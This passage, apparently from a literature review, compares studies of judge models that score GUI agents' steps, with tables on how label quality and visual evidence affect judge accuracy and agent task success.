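Self-ranking achieves 3.4 of the 3.7 points gained in the first column and 2.5 of the 2.9 in the second, which suggests that most of the gain comes from having several candidates to rank. Chen and colleagues nonetheless call the improvement from self-ranking minor and the one from GUI-Shepherd substantially larger. The first column also doesn't measure wrong-target actions, because a click on Cancel has the same type as a click on Save.

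Three versions of the judge, trained on labels of different quality, each selected actions on AndroidWorld. The more accurate versions helped more.

| Source of the labels | Judge's accuracy | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 86.3% | 33.6% |
| GPT-4o, improved prompt | 89.7% | 34.4% |
| Human experts | 94.9% | 36.2% |

Higher judge accuracy went with more completed tasks, but the relationship is weak. An 8.6-point increase in accuracy corresponds to three more completed tasks. A study that measured only task completion could easily miss a real improvement in the judge or mistake luck for one. Every version had the same visual input, so the experiment supports the use of better labels but doesn't test whether the screenshot helps.

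### The main comparisons

In the table, "isolates vision" means that only the visual evidence changed.

| Study | Change | Measure | Effect | Isolates vision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Written before-and-after comparisons added | F1 on error steps | 34.3% to 38.7% | Partly; other visual evidence remains |
| Wan and colleagues | Questions about chosen screenshots added | F1 on error steps | 38.7% to 45.7% | Partly; also adds reasoning |
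| *Bel* | Text, then screenshot with coordinates, then drawn mark | Agent's right steps | Full gain only with the mark | Largely, but doesn't measure verdicts |
| Shang and colleagues | Actions grouped by subgoal | Step accuracy | 70.8% to 81.3% | No |
| *OSReward* | Agent's thoughts and actions removed | Whole-task accuracy | −7.2 points | No; tests the text |
| Chen and colleagues | Judge added for selection or training | Task success | +5.1 or +7.7 points | No |
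| Lee and colleagues | Marker removed | Task success | −4.5 and −5.1 points | Largely, but doesn't measure verdicts |
| Qian's VisCritic | Descriptions of expected changes replaced by image features | Step F1 | 66.2% to 84.6% | Partly; source of labels unclear |
| Ma and colleagues | Changes marked and described before the verdict | Step accuracy | 80.4% to 87.5% | No; the steps also differ |
| *GUI-PRA* | Criteria and tools for inspecting the screenshot added | Step accuracy | +0.7 and +1.1 points | No; both judges see images |
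| *AJ-Bench* | Access to the live software added | Whole-task F1 on graphical tasks | +24 and +14 points | No |
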